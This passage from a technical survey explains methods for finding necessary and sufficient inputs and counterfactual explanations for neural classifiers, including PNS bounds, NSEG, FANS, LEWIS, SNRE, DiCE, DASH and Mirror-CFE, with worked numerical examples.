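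The brain-scan experiment used a dataset of 752,803 scans that radiologists had labelled for haemorrhages, and a ResNet18 network that detects them. For each of 20 scans that the network classified as "bleeding", the researchers learned three masks, with $\alpha$ set to 1, 0.5 and 0. In the scans they show, the sufficient sets marked one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage. In one scan with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set contained only the bleeding on the left, and the necessary set contained both sides.

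This is expected if each haemorrhage alone is enough for the decision, as in the rule "a or b". A necessary set must then include every haemorrhage, so it also contains a sufficient set. The masks learned with equal weights were nearly identical to the necessary ones. A doctor who wants to find every haemorrhage could miss some by relying on the sufficient set alone, which would be dangerous.

Four existing methods, including Integrated Gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, often found sufficient regions in these scans, but none found necessary ones. These methods do not search for necessary regions, so the result mainly shows that a region they rank highly may not be necessary.

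The smile experiment used 30,000 photographs of celebrities and a network that was about 94 percent accurate at detecting smiles. The researchers trained one mask-drawing network for each test and compared the results on 100 smiling faces. The smile alone was sufficient, but a generative model that redrew it produced another smile. The necessary sets added mainly the dimples and eyes. When the model redrew this larger region, half of the new faces did not smile, and the classifier's decision changed for those. The region counts as necessary under the gap rule because the rule compares an average with the blank score. A rule that required the decision to change every time would reject the same region.

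The necessary sets also did better on the factual test than the sets chosen for that test, because they were slightly larger. As with the scans, the necessary set was already decisive, so combining the tests added little. The combined rule is more useful for decisions like the four-input example, where a small necessary set can contain part of every route to the decision without containing all of any route.

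### Bounds on passing both tests

Small average gaps do not show how often a set passes both tests in the same case. Pearl's PNS, the chance that a case responds both ways, addresses this more directly. Jin Tian and Pearl worked out what the two separate success rates reveal about it. Let $k$ be the share of cases in which keeping the set preserves the decision, and $r$ the share in which removing it changes the decision. Then

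$$\max(0,\ k + r - 1) \;\leq\; PNS \;\leq\; \min(k,\, r)$$

Suppose the set passes the factual test in 90 of 100 cases and the counterfactual test in 80. If no case fails both tests, 30 cases fail one of them and 70 pass both. If the 10 cases that fail the factual test also fail the counterfactual test, 80 pass both. The PNS is therefore between 0.70 and 0.80. With pass rates of 1.0 and 0.1, the bounds meet and the PNS is exactly 0.10. Tian and Pearl proved that nobody can narrow the range without more data or stronger assumptions.

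One such assumption is monotonicity, which in medicine means that the exposure never prevents the disease. Under this assumption, the PNS in the earlier leukemia example was exactly 1.6 in ten thousand. If we drop it but still assume that exposure was unrelated to other risks, the PNS could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.3 in ten thousand, and the probability that a death among the exposed children was due to the fallout could be from 37.5 to 100 percent.

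For the two tests, monotonicity means that no case fails both, so the PNS equals the lower bound. Monotonicity often does not hold during a search, because the search has to go through many poor sets. In the four-input rule, for example, each input on its own fails both tests.

### NSEG: maximising the lower bound

Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, avoid assuming monotonicity by searching for the explanation with the highest lower bound. Their method, NSEG, treats the network's probability for the original class $c$ as the chance of that decision. If $M$ is a mask over the table of links $A$, the bound is

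$$PNS \geq \max\Big(0,\ p_c(A \odot M) - \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[p_c(A \odot (1 - M + \epsilon))\big]\Big)$$

NSEG computes the first probability from the kept links. It computes the second as an average over graphs made mostly of the other links, with random numbers $\epsilon$ that strengthen some links and weaken others. CF² instead uses a single graph, containing exactly the links that were not kept. NSEG then adjusts the mask by gradient descent, with the same kinds of penalty as GNNExplainer.

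NSEG can also select which nodes' attributes to keep. An alternative graph may then differ from the explanation in its links, its attributes or both, and NSEG gives each possibility a weight of one third. For one molecule that the network classified as mutagenic, the explanation alone gave that class a probability of 0.93. For one alternative of each kind, the probability was 0.41 with different links, 0.38 with different attributes and 0.44 with both. These three average 0.41, so the estimated lower bound is 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

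Cai and colleagues criticise CF² for making users set the trade-off between the tests by hand. But for two classes and equal weights, the CF² loss also falls as the difference between the same two kinds of probability grows, until one of them reaches its margin. NSEG justifies equal weighting in terms of PNS, but users must still set the penalty for large masks, which ranged from 0.0001 to 0.01 across five datasets.

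The researchers compared the methods with a harmonic mean of the two success rates, as Tan and colleagues had done. These are the scores in percent after rounding the masks to whole links:

| Graphs | CF-GNNExplainer | CF² | NSEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted houses | 33.2 | 43.7 | 86.9 |
| Planted rings | 46.0 | 43.0 | 39.3 |
| Planted grids | 31.7 | 48.8 | 99.6 |
| Molecules | 3.7 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
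| Photographs turned into graphs | 12.7 | 64.2 | 78.8 |

On the houses, CF²'s sets nearly always passed the counterfactual test but passed the factual test only 28 percent of the time. NSEG's sets passed these tests 77 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. On the photographs, GNNExplainer scored highest, at 92.6. On the rings, only 25 percent of NSEG's sets passed the counterfactual test, which the researchers attribute to the rounding. A version of NSEG that optimised only necessity scored 64.8 on the rings.

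As with CF², the planted shapes are a more independent check than the two success rates. When each method ranked the links, 88.6 percent of NSEG's top choices belonged to the planted house, compared with 80.3 percent for CF² and 83.7 percent for PGExplainer. NSEG was also slightly ahead on the grids, but PGExplainer was more accurate on the rings. Cai and colleagues did not use the molecules for this check. Only 76 percent of the compounds with a nitro group attached to an aromatic ring are mutagenic, and only 53 percent of those with an amino group attached to one, although earlier studies had treated these groups as the correct explanation.

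### FANS: testing similar cases in two stages

FANS, the method of Chen and colleagues, estimates the PNS itself instead of a bound. Its motivation is the earlier classifier that returns "yes" when $x_1 - x_2$ is greater than 1. In the case (1, 1, 1), replacing either $x_1$ or $x_3$ with zero leaves the decision at "no", so methods that alter only this case may give both inputs a score of zero. But $x_1$ affects the decision in other cases, whereas $x_3$ never does. FANS therefore tests cases similar to the one under study:

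1. Take a sample of real cases, giving more weight to those that resemble the original on the inputs to be altered in the next step.
2. Alter the inputs outside the chosen set, giving each a 50 percent chance of replacement. Redraw the sample so that cases whose output barely changed appear more often.
3. Return to the unaltered versions of these cases. Alter the chosen set instead, again at random, and record how often the output changes by more than a small threshold.
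4. Repeat the process with the alterations swapped. Select cases in which altering the chosen set changed the output, then record how often altering the other inputs leaves it unchanged.
5. Add the shares from steps 3 and 4, weighting each by how common the cases selected for it were.

Chen and colleagues call the share in step 3 the PS and the share in step 4 the PN. This reverses the usage here, because in FANS the "cause" is altering a set and the "effect" is a change in the output. Their PS therefore measures success on the counterfactual test, and their PN measures success on the factual test.

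Suppose that in 100 similar cases a set passes the factual test 90 times, the counterfactual test 80 times and both tests 75 times. Among the 90 cases, the share that also pass the counterfactual test is 75/90. Among the 80, the share that also pass the factual test is 75/80. If an analyst is equally likely to start with either test, the weighted sum is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.90 \times \tfrac{75}{90} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.80 \times \tfrac{75}{80} = 0.75$$

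This is exactly the share that passes both tests, whereas the two separate rates could only place it between 0.70 and 0.80.

In practice, FANS uses looser versions of the tests. Each input has only an even chance of being replaced, so about half of the other inputs stay in place during the factual test. The threshold for counting a change in output is also low. It is based on how much the output varies when the researchers add tiny amounts of noise to the inputs, so a change can count even if the decision stays the same. Chen and colleagues say the method's main limitation is its rough rules for setting this threshold and choosing similar cases.

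They compared FANS with 18 other methods on three image datasets and three graphs, though not every method ran on both kinds of data. These are the results on the graphs, where "kept" is the share of decisions that stayed the same with only the chosen inputs and "changed" is the share that changed without them:

| Graph | FANS: kept | FANS: changed | CF²: kept | CF²: changed | NSEG: kept | NSEG: changed |
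|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted houses in communities | 100% | 70% | 93% | 47% | 90% | 52% |
| CiteSeer | 100% | 76% | 100% | 22% | 100% | 16% |
| PubMed | 100% | 43% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 8% |

Every FANS set passed the factual test, so the share that passed both tests equals the share that passed the counterfactual test, for example 76 percent on CiteSeer. NSEG did poorly, although several of the same researchers had designed it. FANS trailed two other methods at finding the planted houses. It recovered 58 percent of the correct links, compared with 62 percent for CF² and 60 percent for PGExplainer. On photographs from CIFAR-10, it barely beat Integrated Gradients, 63.6 to 63.5, on a test that removes the top-ranked regions one after another.

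Leaving out steps 2 and 3 on CiteSeer and PubMed made the explanations fail the factual test much more often, and leaving out step 4 made them fail the counterfactual test more often. Both parts of the score therefore seem to contribute.

### LEWIS: changing attributes of people

FANS needs a sample of similar cases but no theory of how their inputs affect one another. In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) require such a theory for decisions about people. Their program, LEWIS (after David Lewis), uses a causal diagram showing which attributes influence which others. If longer employment leads to higher savings, for example, LEWIS can count the effect of the extra savings as part of the effect of employment.

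LEWIS scores an attribute differently depending on the decision. For an approved applicant, the necessity score is the probability that a different value would have led to a rejection. For a rejected applicant, the sufficiency score is the probability that a different value would have led to an approval. These definitions follow Pearl's PN and PS more closely than the two tests do. In particular, a high sufficiency score does not mean that the attribute would be enough without the rest of the application.

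A loan classifier built from the German credit data illustrates the scores. For Maeve, a rejected applicant, the purpose of the loan has a sufficiency score of 28 percent, the probability that changing it to "furniture" would have led to approval. For Irrfan, an approved applicant, credit history has a necessity score of 53 percent, the probability that a worse history would have led to rejection. LEWIS also calculates scores for groups and for the whole population, including one for necessity and sufficiency together. In the loan example, raising the status attribute was more likely to reverse a rejection for men than for women.

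Changing one field on Maeve's form and rerunning the classifier would give a definite yes or no. LEWIS gives a probability because Galhotra and colleagues assume that the diagram is known but the exact equations linking the attributes are not. They estimate the scores from past inputs and decisions where they can, and otherwise calculate bounds. LEWIS also requires each attribute's values to be ordered from worse to better. If nobody can supply that order, it infers one from the classifier's decisions. The scores are useful for estimating what a change in a person's life would do, but they can be wrong if the diagram is wrong.

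### SNRE: a region of inputs and a region of outputs

The methods so far select the inputs that matter. SNRE, which Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply to tabular data in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, also finds the range of values that matters. It learns an input region $I$ and an output region $O$ such that cases inside $I$ receive scores in $O$ and cases outside $I$ do not. For a lender, $I$ might be a range of incomes and debts, and $O$ might be all scores above 0.8.

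SNRE measures how well the regions match by drawing one case from inside $I$ and, independently, another from outside it:

$$PNS(I, O) = P\big(f(x) \in O \mid x \in I\big) \times P\big(f(x') \notin O \mid x' \notin I\big)$$

Multiplying is correct here because the two draws are independent. The exact set of all cases with scores in $O$ would have a PNS of 1, but for a neural network its shape is usually far too complicated to understand. SNRE restricts the input region to shapes that a quadratic formula can describe, such as ellipses:

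$$I = \{x : x^\top W x + w^\top x + b \leq 0\}$$

Gradient descent adjusts $W$, $w$, $b$, the limits of the output region, and a mask that selects the columns to use. To measure the effect of the selected columns alone, the program fills in the others from many cases and averages the results.

In a simple demonstration, a classifier separated an inner disk of points from a ring around it. SNRE's input region gradually shrank to fit the disk, while the lower limit of the output region rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Learning the two regions together helped because points near the boundary get uncertain scores, so a stricter output region moves the input region towards clear cases.

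The main experiment compared SNRE with 17 other methods on four tables. In each table, a small neural network made the decisions, and the researchers measured the regions on cases not used for learning them. They fixed the output region in advance for the other methods. These are some of the PNS scores:

| Data | SNRE | Best other method | FANS | LEWIS | CF² | NSEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
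| Mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.380 | 0.503 | 0.261 | 0.268 |
| Loan delinquency | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.538 | 0.347 | 0.247 | 0.316 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.679 | 0.675 | 0.730 | 0.597 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.546 | 0.458 | 0.470 | 0.467 |

The methods in the last four columns choose inputs rather than regions, so the comparison is not a fair test of them. To include them, the researchers drew a box around typical values of the chosen inputs, and a low score may reflect a poorly drawn box. On each table, the best method other than SNRE learns rules or decision trees, which makes it a better comparison. SNRE's lead over these methods was modest on three tables. On German credit, the difference of 0.03 was about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

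SNRE is useful for describing a pattern in a classifier's behaviour across many cases, but it doesn't show which inputs decided a particular case. A case can also get a score in the output region without being in the input region.

### The same figures under different rules

The rules are easiest to compare when they all start from the same two success rates. The last two columns are Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share of cases that pass both tests:

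| Success rates | Mean | Harmonic mean | Product | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.847 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 and 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

With the mean, success on one test makes up for failure on the other at a fixed rate. This makes it convenient for a search by gradient descent, especially if one test should have more weight. It is a poor final measure because a set that almost never passes the counterfactual test can still score 0.55.

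The lower bound is twice the equally weighted mean minus one, or zero if that is negative. It therefore ranks explanations in the same order as the mean, except that all those with a mean of 0.5 or less get zero. The bound is easier to interpret than the mean, because a value of 0.70 means that at least 70 percent of cases pass both tests, however the two results are related. It is useful when published results give only the two separate rates.

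The harmonic mean is useful for ranking methods when failing either test is a serious flaw. But the share of cases that pass both tests can't exceed the smaller of the two rates, and the harmonic mean is never lower than that rate. In the first row, for example, the harmonic mean is 0.847, although at most 80 percent of cases can pass both tests.

The product of the two pass rates equals the share that passes both tests only if the results are independent. SNRE ensures independence by drawing its two cases separately. Independence is doubtful when both tests apply to the same case, because an overdetermined decision makes the factual test easier to pass and the counterfactual test harder.

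With a classifier, an analyst can usually avoid these assumptions by running both tests on every case and counting how many pass both. This takes no more runs than measuring the two rates separately. FANS does the same using random alterations and similar cases, which is worthwhile if the explanation should hold beyond a single case and replacement value. For one case with a fixed replacement value, the analyst needs no probability, because the set either passes both tests or does not.

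## Changing inputs instead of removing them: counterfactual explanations for neural classifiers

Removing inputs often cannot reverse a decision that depends on something missing, such as a loan rejection for lack of a credit history. In a counterfactual explanation, an analyst can also add or change inputs, for example by adding a credit history, raising an income or drawing a tumour into a healthy scan.

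The counterfactual test puts fixed replacement values in a chosen set of inputs. A search for a counterfactual explanation chooses the inputs and their new values together. If $v$ is the original case, $c$ its decision and $d$ a measure of distance, the aim is to find

$$\min_{x'} d(v, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') \neq c$$

A counterfactual explanation shows how far each input value has to change to alter the classifier's decision, which removing inputs cannot show. But it may reveal little about the inputs that were already there. With the earlier spam filter, adding "prize" to an email that contains only "lunch" changes its classification to spam, but this does not mean that the filter let the original email through because of "lunch".

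### The original formula

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the standard version for tables of data in 2017. They combine the two aims in one quantity, which gradient descent can minimise:

$$\lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(v, x'), \qquad d(v, x') = \sum_j \frac{|v_j - x'_j|}{MAD_j}$$

Here $f(x')$ is the classifier's score, $y'$ is the score the analyst wants, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to reaching it. $MAD_j$ is the median absolute deviation of column $j$, a measure of how much its values usually vary. Dividing by it makes changes in different columns comparable.

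Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. The bank's network scores the applicant 0.20, and approval requires at least 0.50. Near this applicant, each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.02 to the score, and each £1,000 of debt paid off adds 0.05. Reaching 0.50 therefore takes either £15,000 more income or £6,000 less debt. To compare these changes, the analyst divides each by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for debt. The income change has a distance of 1.5 and the debt change a distance of 3, so the closest counterfactual is the same applicant with an income of £45,000. If the analyst measured distance in pounds, the closest counterfactual would be the same applicant with a debt of £6,000.

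The result also depends on $\lambda$. With a target score of 0.55, the formula has its minimum at these points:

| $\lambda$ | New income | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £35,000 | 0.30 | rejected |
| 100 | £46,250 | 0.525 | approved |
| 1,000 | £47,375 | 0.5475 | approved |

When $\lambda$ is small, the formula gives more weight to staying close to the original than to getting an approval. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. A target of exactly 0.50 would never produce an approval here, because the score always stops slightly short of the target. Pal, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) point out in *DASH* that, in general, minimising a penalty does not guarantee a valid result.

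### What people ask of a counterfactual

A changed decision and a short distance are seldom enough. Researchers usually make six demands:

| Demand | Usual name | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The decision changes | validity | The score reaches 0.50 |
| The new case is close to the original | proximity | The distance is 1.5, not 15 |
| Few inputs change | sparsity | Only income changes |
| The new case could exist | plausibility or realism | Real applicants have similar incomes and debts |
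| The person could make the change | actionability | Age and birthplace stay fixed |
| Several answers differ from each other | diversity | One raises income, another reduces debt |

In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) add faithfulness, meaning that the counterfactual should reflect the features and boundaries the classifier has learned.

These demands can conflict. Actionability, for example, can rule out every valid answer. The choice of distance also affects how many inputs change. Here are the closest counterfactuals for the loan applicant under three common measures, all in units of median absolute deviation:

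| Distance | Smallest value | New income | New debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes ($\ell_1$) | 1.5 | £45,000 | £12,000 |
| Straight-line distance ($\ell_2$) | 1.34 | £42,000 | £10,800 |
| Largest single change ($\ell_\infty$) | 1.0 | £40,000 | £10,000 |

All three cases reach exactly 0.50. The sum of the changes favours one large change, while the other two measures spread the change over both columns.

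### Several answers at once

Someone who cannot earn another £15,000 needs a different answer. Wachter and colleagues suggest repeating the search from new random starting points, but several searches may end at the same place. DiCE, a program by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), instead searches for $k$ counterfactuals $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together and rewards differences between them:

$$\min_{c_1, \dots, c_k}\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \text{loss}\big(f(c_i), y'\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i, v) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

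The determinant of the table $K$ is close to 1 when all the counterfactuals are far apart and close to 0 when two nearly coincide. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$. A counterfactual that raises income to £45,000 and one that cuts debt to £6,000 are 4.5 apart, which gives 0.97. Counterfactuals with incomes of £45,000 and £46,000 are 0.1 apart, which gives 0.17. The diversity term can make individual counterfactuals worse, since those that are far from each other tend to be farther from the original too.

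### What must be present and what must be absent

In *Explanations based on the Missing*, Amit Dhurandhar and colleagues (2018) combine a factual search with a search for additions. A pertinent positive is a small part of the case that is enough by itself to produce the decision. A pertinent negative is something absent from the case whose addition would change the decision. In their example, a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, which are the pertinent positive. These symptoms fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills, the pertinent negative, points to flu.

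If $\delta$ is the part to keep or add, the two conditions are

$$\text{positive: } f(\delta) = c, \ \delta \text{ inside } v \qquad\qquad \text{negative: } f(v + \delta) \neq c, \ \delta \text{ outside } v$$

Both searches penalise large values of $\delta$. They can also penalise unrealistic results, using a second network that has learned to reproduce typical cases and reproduces unusual ones badly.

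A pertinent positive is a sufficient set, but it does not have to be decisive. If the rule is "a or b" and both inputs are present, a alone is a pertinent positive. There is no pertinent negative, because no addition can change the output from yes to no.

### From swapped regions to generated images

Changing one pixel value in a photograph rarely means anything to a person. Goyal and colleagues (2019) instead took changes from a second photograph that the classifier assigns to another class. Their program copies regions from it into the original until the decision changes. At each step, it searches the possible swaps in the classifier's internal feature maps and keeps the best one. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, the results of such methods are often hard to interpret, and the searches frequently fail.

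Many later methods produce the new image with a generative model. Some use a GAN, in which one network learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Newer methods often use a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. These models can produce realistic pictures, but the pictures also reflect what the generative model has learned about how a healthy lung or a smiling face looks.

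To tie the changes more closely to the classifier, Chowdhury and colleagues start from its own boundary between two classes. Most of the network turns an image into a list of features, $z$, and a final layer gives each class a score. The boundary between the original class and the target class is where their scores are equal, or $w^\top z + b = 0$, where $w$ and $b$ are the differences between the two classes' weights and offsets. Their method, Mirror-CFE, treats this boundary as a mirror and moves the features straight through it:

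$$z_k = z - 2k\,\frac{w^\top z + b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The starting point is $k = 0$, the boundary is at $k = 0.5$, and the mirror image is at $k = 1$, where the gap between the two classes' scores is reversed. If the target class starts two points behind and only these two classes count, its probability is 0.12 at the start, 0.50 at the boundary, 0.60 at $k = 0.6$ and 0.88 at the mirror image.

A generator then learns to turn each of these points into a picture. During training, the classifier has to give the picture the same probabilities as the point it came from, and a second network has to classify it as realistic. Chowdhury and colleagues first added the usual penalty for differing from the original pixels, but the generator learned to add imperceptible noise that fooled the classifier. They replaced this penalty with one that keeps relative distances between pictures similar to those between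 their features. The resulting series of pictures shows the change step by step. However, the classifier determines only the position of each point, so some visible details may come from the generator.

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, try to control which features change. They use an adversarial attack to push an image towards the target class, and a diffusion model to filter out meaningless noise. A separate small classifier predicts the class from features that the researchers consider spurious, and the changes to the image must leave that prediction nearly unchanged. Finally, they restore the parts of the image that did not need to change. For a traffic sign, they aim to change what is printed on it but not its shape.

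A counterfactual method that avoids changing spurious features can produce more sensible images, but it is less useful for auditing the classifier. If a classifier recognises stop signs by their shape, a method that avoids changing the shape will hide that reliance. Qiao and colleagues accept that the classifier may use spurious features, but consider changes to those features unhelpful to a person.

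### Altering medical images with the classifier's own evidence

In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues took the opposite view in their work on medical images. They want to find the smallest change that makes the classifier see disease, even if no doctor would. They avoid generative models, since it is hard to tell whether a picture from one reflects the classifier or the generator. Instead, they use ReX, the program described earlier, to find the pixels behind past diagnoses:

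1. Run ReX in advance on training images that the classifier labels as diseased, and store the explanation for each.
2. Take an image labelled healthy and find the diseased image closest to it.
3. List the different pixel values in that image's explanation, in order.
4. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of the diseased image's explanation. A clinician can choose another position.
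5. Move each pixel in the rectangle step by step towards the nearest value on the list, rerunning the classifier each time. If the decision has not changed when the image reaches a distance limit, try a larger rectangle.
6. Smooth the edges of the altered patch.

The method always gives the same result for the same image and does not require training an extra network. The researchers tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which the classifiers had labelled negative, some wrongly. They counted a result as a success if the decision changed and the altered image stayed within a chosen distance of the original.

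The method worked best with ReX's complete explanations, which are both sufficient and necessary. It succeeded for 85 percent of the brain scans within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a measure designed to match human judgments of similarity, and for 67 percent of the skin lesions within a distance of 0.48. The comparison methods were a GAN, a diffusion model, and simply pasting the stored explanation onto the healthy image. At looser limits, all three did better than the new method on skin lesions, but they changed much more of the image, sometimes replacing the entire lesion. On the brain scans, none of the GAN's results met even the loosest limit on pixel-by-pixel distance, which 99 percent of pairs of different scans met. The GAN's results also looked so alike that it had probably learned one shortcut for all patients.

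The comparison favours a method that makes small changes by design, and the researchers have not yet asked clinicians whether the images help. The ordered list keeps the values of the tumour's pixels but not their arrangement, so a success shows that a patch with tumour-like values was enough for the classifier, not that the classifier recognised a tumour's shape. The published procedure does not rerun the classifier after smoothing, so an analyst should run it again on the final image.

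### The overlap with adversarial examples

Like a counterfactual, an adversarial example is a small change to an input that alters the classifier's decision. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites one paper that defines adversarial examples as the counterfactuals that the classifier gets wrong, and another that proves the two are equivalent under certain conditions. This raises the objection that a counterfactual may only trick the classifier, as when invisible noise changes "healthy" to "tumour" and teaches a doctor nothing about tumours.

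One reply is that the doctor does learn something about the classifier, which is all that an audit like Kelly and colleagues' requires. For people who want to act on the result, a better reply is to restrict the changes. Pal and colleagues borrow techniques from adversarial attacks but apply them to tables, where a search has to respect limits such as a fixed birthplace or an age that can only rise. Their program, DASH, repeats four steps for up to ten rounds:

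1. Change one input at a time. The network's weights limit how quickly input $j$ can change the score. If the limit is $L_j$ and the score is $\Delta$ short of its target, the input has to change by at least $\Delta / L_j$.
2. At the most promising cases, use the gradient $g$ to estimate the distance to the boundary, $\Delta / \|g\|_*$, and change several inputs together if the distance measure favours it.
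3. Take steps of this kind both from the current case and from the original, and adjust every new case to respect the limits.
4. Keep up to 16 promising cases for the next round.

When distance is measured as the sum of the changes, $\|g\|_*$ is the steepest slope for any single input. One unit of income adds 0.2 to the loan applicant's score and one unit of debt adds 0.1, so the estimate is 0.30 / 0.2 = 1.5, the distance found earlier. The estimate is exact if the network is linear over that distance. After the search ends, DASH moves the best answer back towards the original input as far as it can without losing the new decision.

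Pal and colleagues ran DASH and nine other fast methods on 9,000 searches over four tables, with networks of 2 to 32 layers. DASH found a valid counterfactual within 5 percent of the smallest distance found by any of the ten methods in 94.6 percent of searches, with a median time of 0.061 seconds. The next best method, an adaptation of a standard adversarial attack, did so in 41.1 percent of searches, with a median time of 0.298 seconds. A slow exact method could prove the smallest possible distance in 3,448 of the searches, and DASH came within 1 percent of it in 82.7 percent of those.

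Two other attack methods, FAB and DeepFool, mostly changed the decision by breaking the limits. So an attack method's answer is often useless as advice, even though it is true of the network. But DASH's advantage depends on the data. On a table of gene activity with only continuous columns, the adapted attack came within 5 percent of the best distance in every search under two of the three distance measures, while DASH did so in 69 to 87 percent of searches. DASH also works only with networks built from one common type of unit, and it cannot prove that no closer answer exists.

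### Answers that could not exist

Even when the value in each column is within its limits, the combination can be impossible. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026) express realism as rules about what a table may not contain. One rule might forbid a row in which a person under 17 has a doctorate. Other rules compare two rows, for example by requiring that a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type have at least as much floor space.

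On four datasets, between 55.9 and 100 percent of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule. Methods designed to give plausible counterfactuals did no better on the one dataset where the researchers tried them. Dhurandhar and colleagues' method found counterfactuals for nine of ten people, and these broke an average of 4.11 rules.

Asael and colleagues repair DiCE's answers by moving each one to the nearest case that obeys the rules, then checking the decision again. In their example, a network valued a one-bedroom, one-bathroom Manhattan condo of 679 square feet at under $1 million. DiCE proposed enlarging it to 1,750 square feet, which broke the floor-space rule because a Brooklyn condo in the data has three bedrooms and two bathrooms in 704 square feet. The program reduced the area to 704 square feet, but that put the valuation back below $1 million, so it ran DiCE again from there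 and reached a valid answer with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet.

The repaired counterfactuals broke no rules. On two datasets they were less than 10 percent farther from the original input than DiCE's, and on a third dataset they were up to about 31 percent farther. On the New York homes data they were 36 to 45 percent closer, because DiCE had changed the inputs more than necessary. The search took up to 10.5 times as long.

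These results depend on the quality of the rules. Because of one cramped condo in Brooklyn, the floor-space rule forbids any one-bedroom, one-bathroom condo larger than 704 square feet, yet the program accepts a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms. The researchers also searched for rules in the same data they used to define realism, so rule violations may not reliably distinguish odd answers from ordinary ones.

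### Changes that cause other changes

A realistic counterfactual case may still be poor advice if changing one input would, in practice, change another. Suppose the loan applicant can earn £15,000 more only by moving to a new job, and the network takes 0.10 off the score of anyone who has recently started their job. The new score is then 0.40 instead of 0.50, and the bank rejects the applicant again. Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their own work makes a similar simplification by setting limits on each feature separately, even though features such as age and education tend to rise together.

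The original counterfactual is still true of the network, but advising the applicant on what to do requires a causal model of the applicant's life, such as the diagram LEWIS uses. Asael and colleagues left methods that need a causal model out of their comparison because none was available for their data, as is usually the case.

### What happens when the model changes

A bank may also retrain its network before the applicant earns more. If each extra £1,000 now adds 0.018 instead of 0.02, an income of £45,000 gives a score of 0.47, and the bank rejects the applicant for an income that the explanation said would be enough. Aiming for a score of 0.55 provides a margin. The applicant would have needed £47,500 under the old network, which still gives 0.515 under the new one.

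Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied how much counterfactual behaviour varies between similarly accurate models. They used pretrained encoders, which turn an image or text into a list of features, and trained a linear classifier on top of each. For each case, a search moved the features a limited distance towards the runner-up class. For handwritten digits, two encoders differed by only 1 percentage point in accuracy but by 65 points in how often the search changed the decision. For film reviews, two language models had the same accuracy but differed by 19 points in how often the decision changed. Some of these gaps may arise because the same distance can be a larger step in one encoder's features than in another's.

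A second experiment avoids that problem by keeping the encoder fixed and retraining only the linear part. Different random starting values were enough to change the success rate substantially, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Gemou and colleagues explain the variation mainly by the distance to the boundary, which they estimate as

$$d_{bd}(z) \approx \frac{|g(z)|}{\|\nabla g(z)\|}$$

where $g(z)$ is the gap between the scores of the top two classes. Predictions of success improved further when they added the distance to nearby real examples of the target class. A search can cross the boundary and still end up far from any such example. The study measured how often searches succeed, not whether a particular counterfactual survives retraining, but it does show that accuracy is a poor guide to which changes will work.

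Altmeyer and colleagues respond by changing the model instead of the search. During training, their program repeatedly generates counterfactuals for some of the training cases and adds penalties to the usual loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \text{loss} + \lambda_{div}\,\text{div} + \lambda_{adv}\,\text{advloss} + \lambda_{reg}\,\text{ridge}$$

The "div" term penalises the model if finished counterfactuals differ too much from real examples of the target class, by the model's own measure. The "advloss" term uses unfinished counterfactuals as adversarial examples, which the model must learn to classify correctly. The last term keeps training stable. The method protects a feature such as age by making the model less sensitive to it. Implausibility fell by up to 90 percent, and the change needed to reach a valid counterfactual with protected features shrank by 19 percent on average. The models also became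 more robust to adversarial attacks.

Counterfactuals can also help correct a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways to stop image classifiers from relying on shortcuts, such as a hospital's marker on an X-ray. Adding counterfactual images to the training data improved performance on new data most consistently.

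### Turning many answers into scores

A single decision can have many valid counterfactuals that point to different inputs. DiCE presents this as a choice for the user, but a long list does not show which inputs mattered most. Mothilal and Tan summarise such lists with scores for each feature. For necessity, they let the search change only that feature, ask for a certain number of different counterfactuals per case, and record the share it finds. For sufficiency, they fix the feature and let everything else change:

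$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{found, only } j \text{ free}}{\text{requested}} \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{found, all free}}{\text{requested}} - \frac{\text{found, } j \text{ fixed}}{\text{requested}}$$

Suppose a search looks for five counterfactuals for each of 200 applicants, or 1,000 in all. If it finds 300 when only income can change, income has a necessity of 0.30. If it finds all 1,000 when everything can change and 980 when income is fixed, income has a sufficiency of 0.02.

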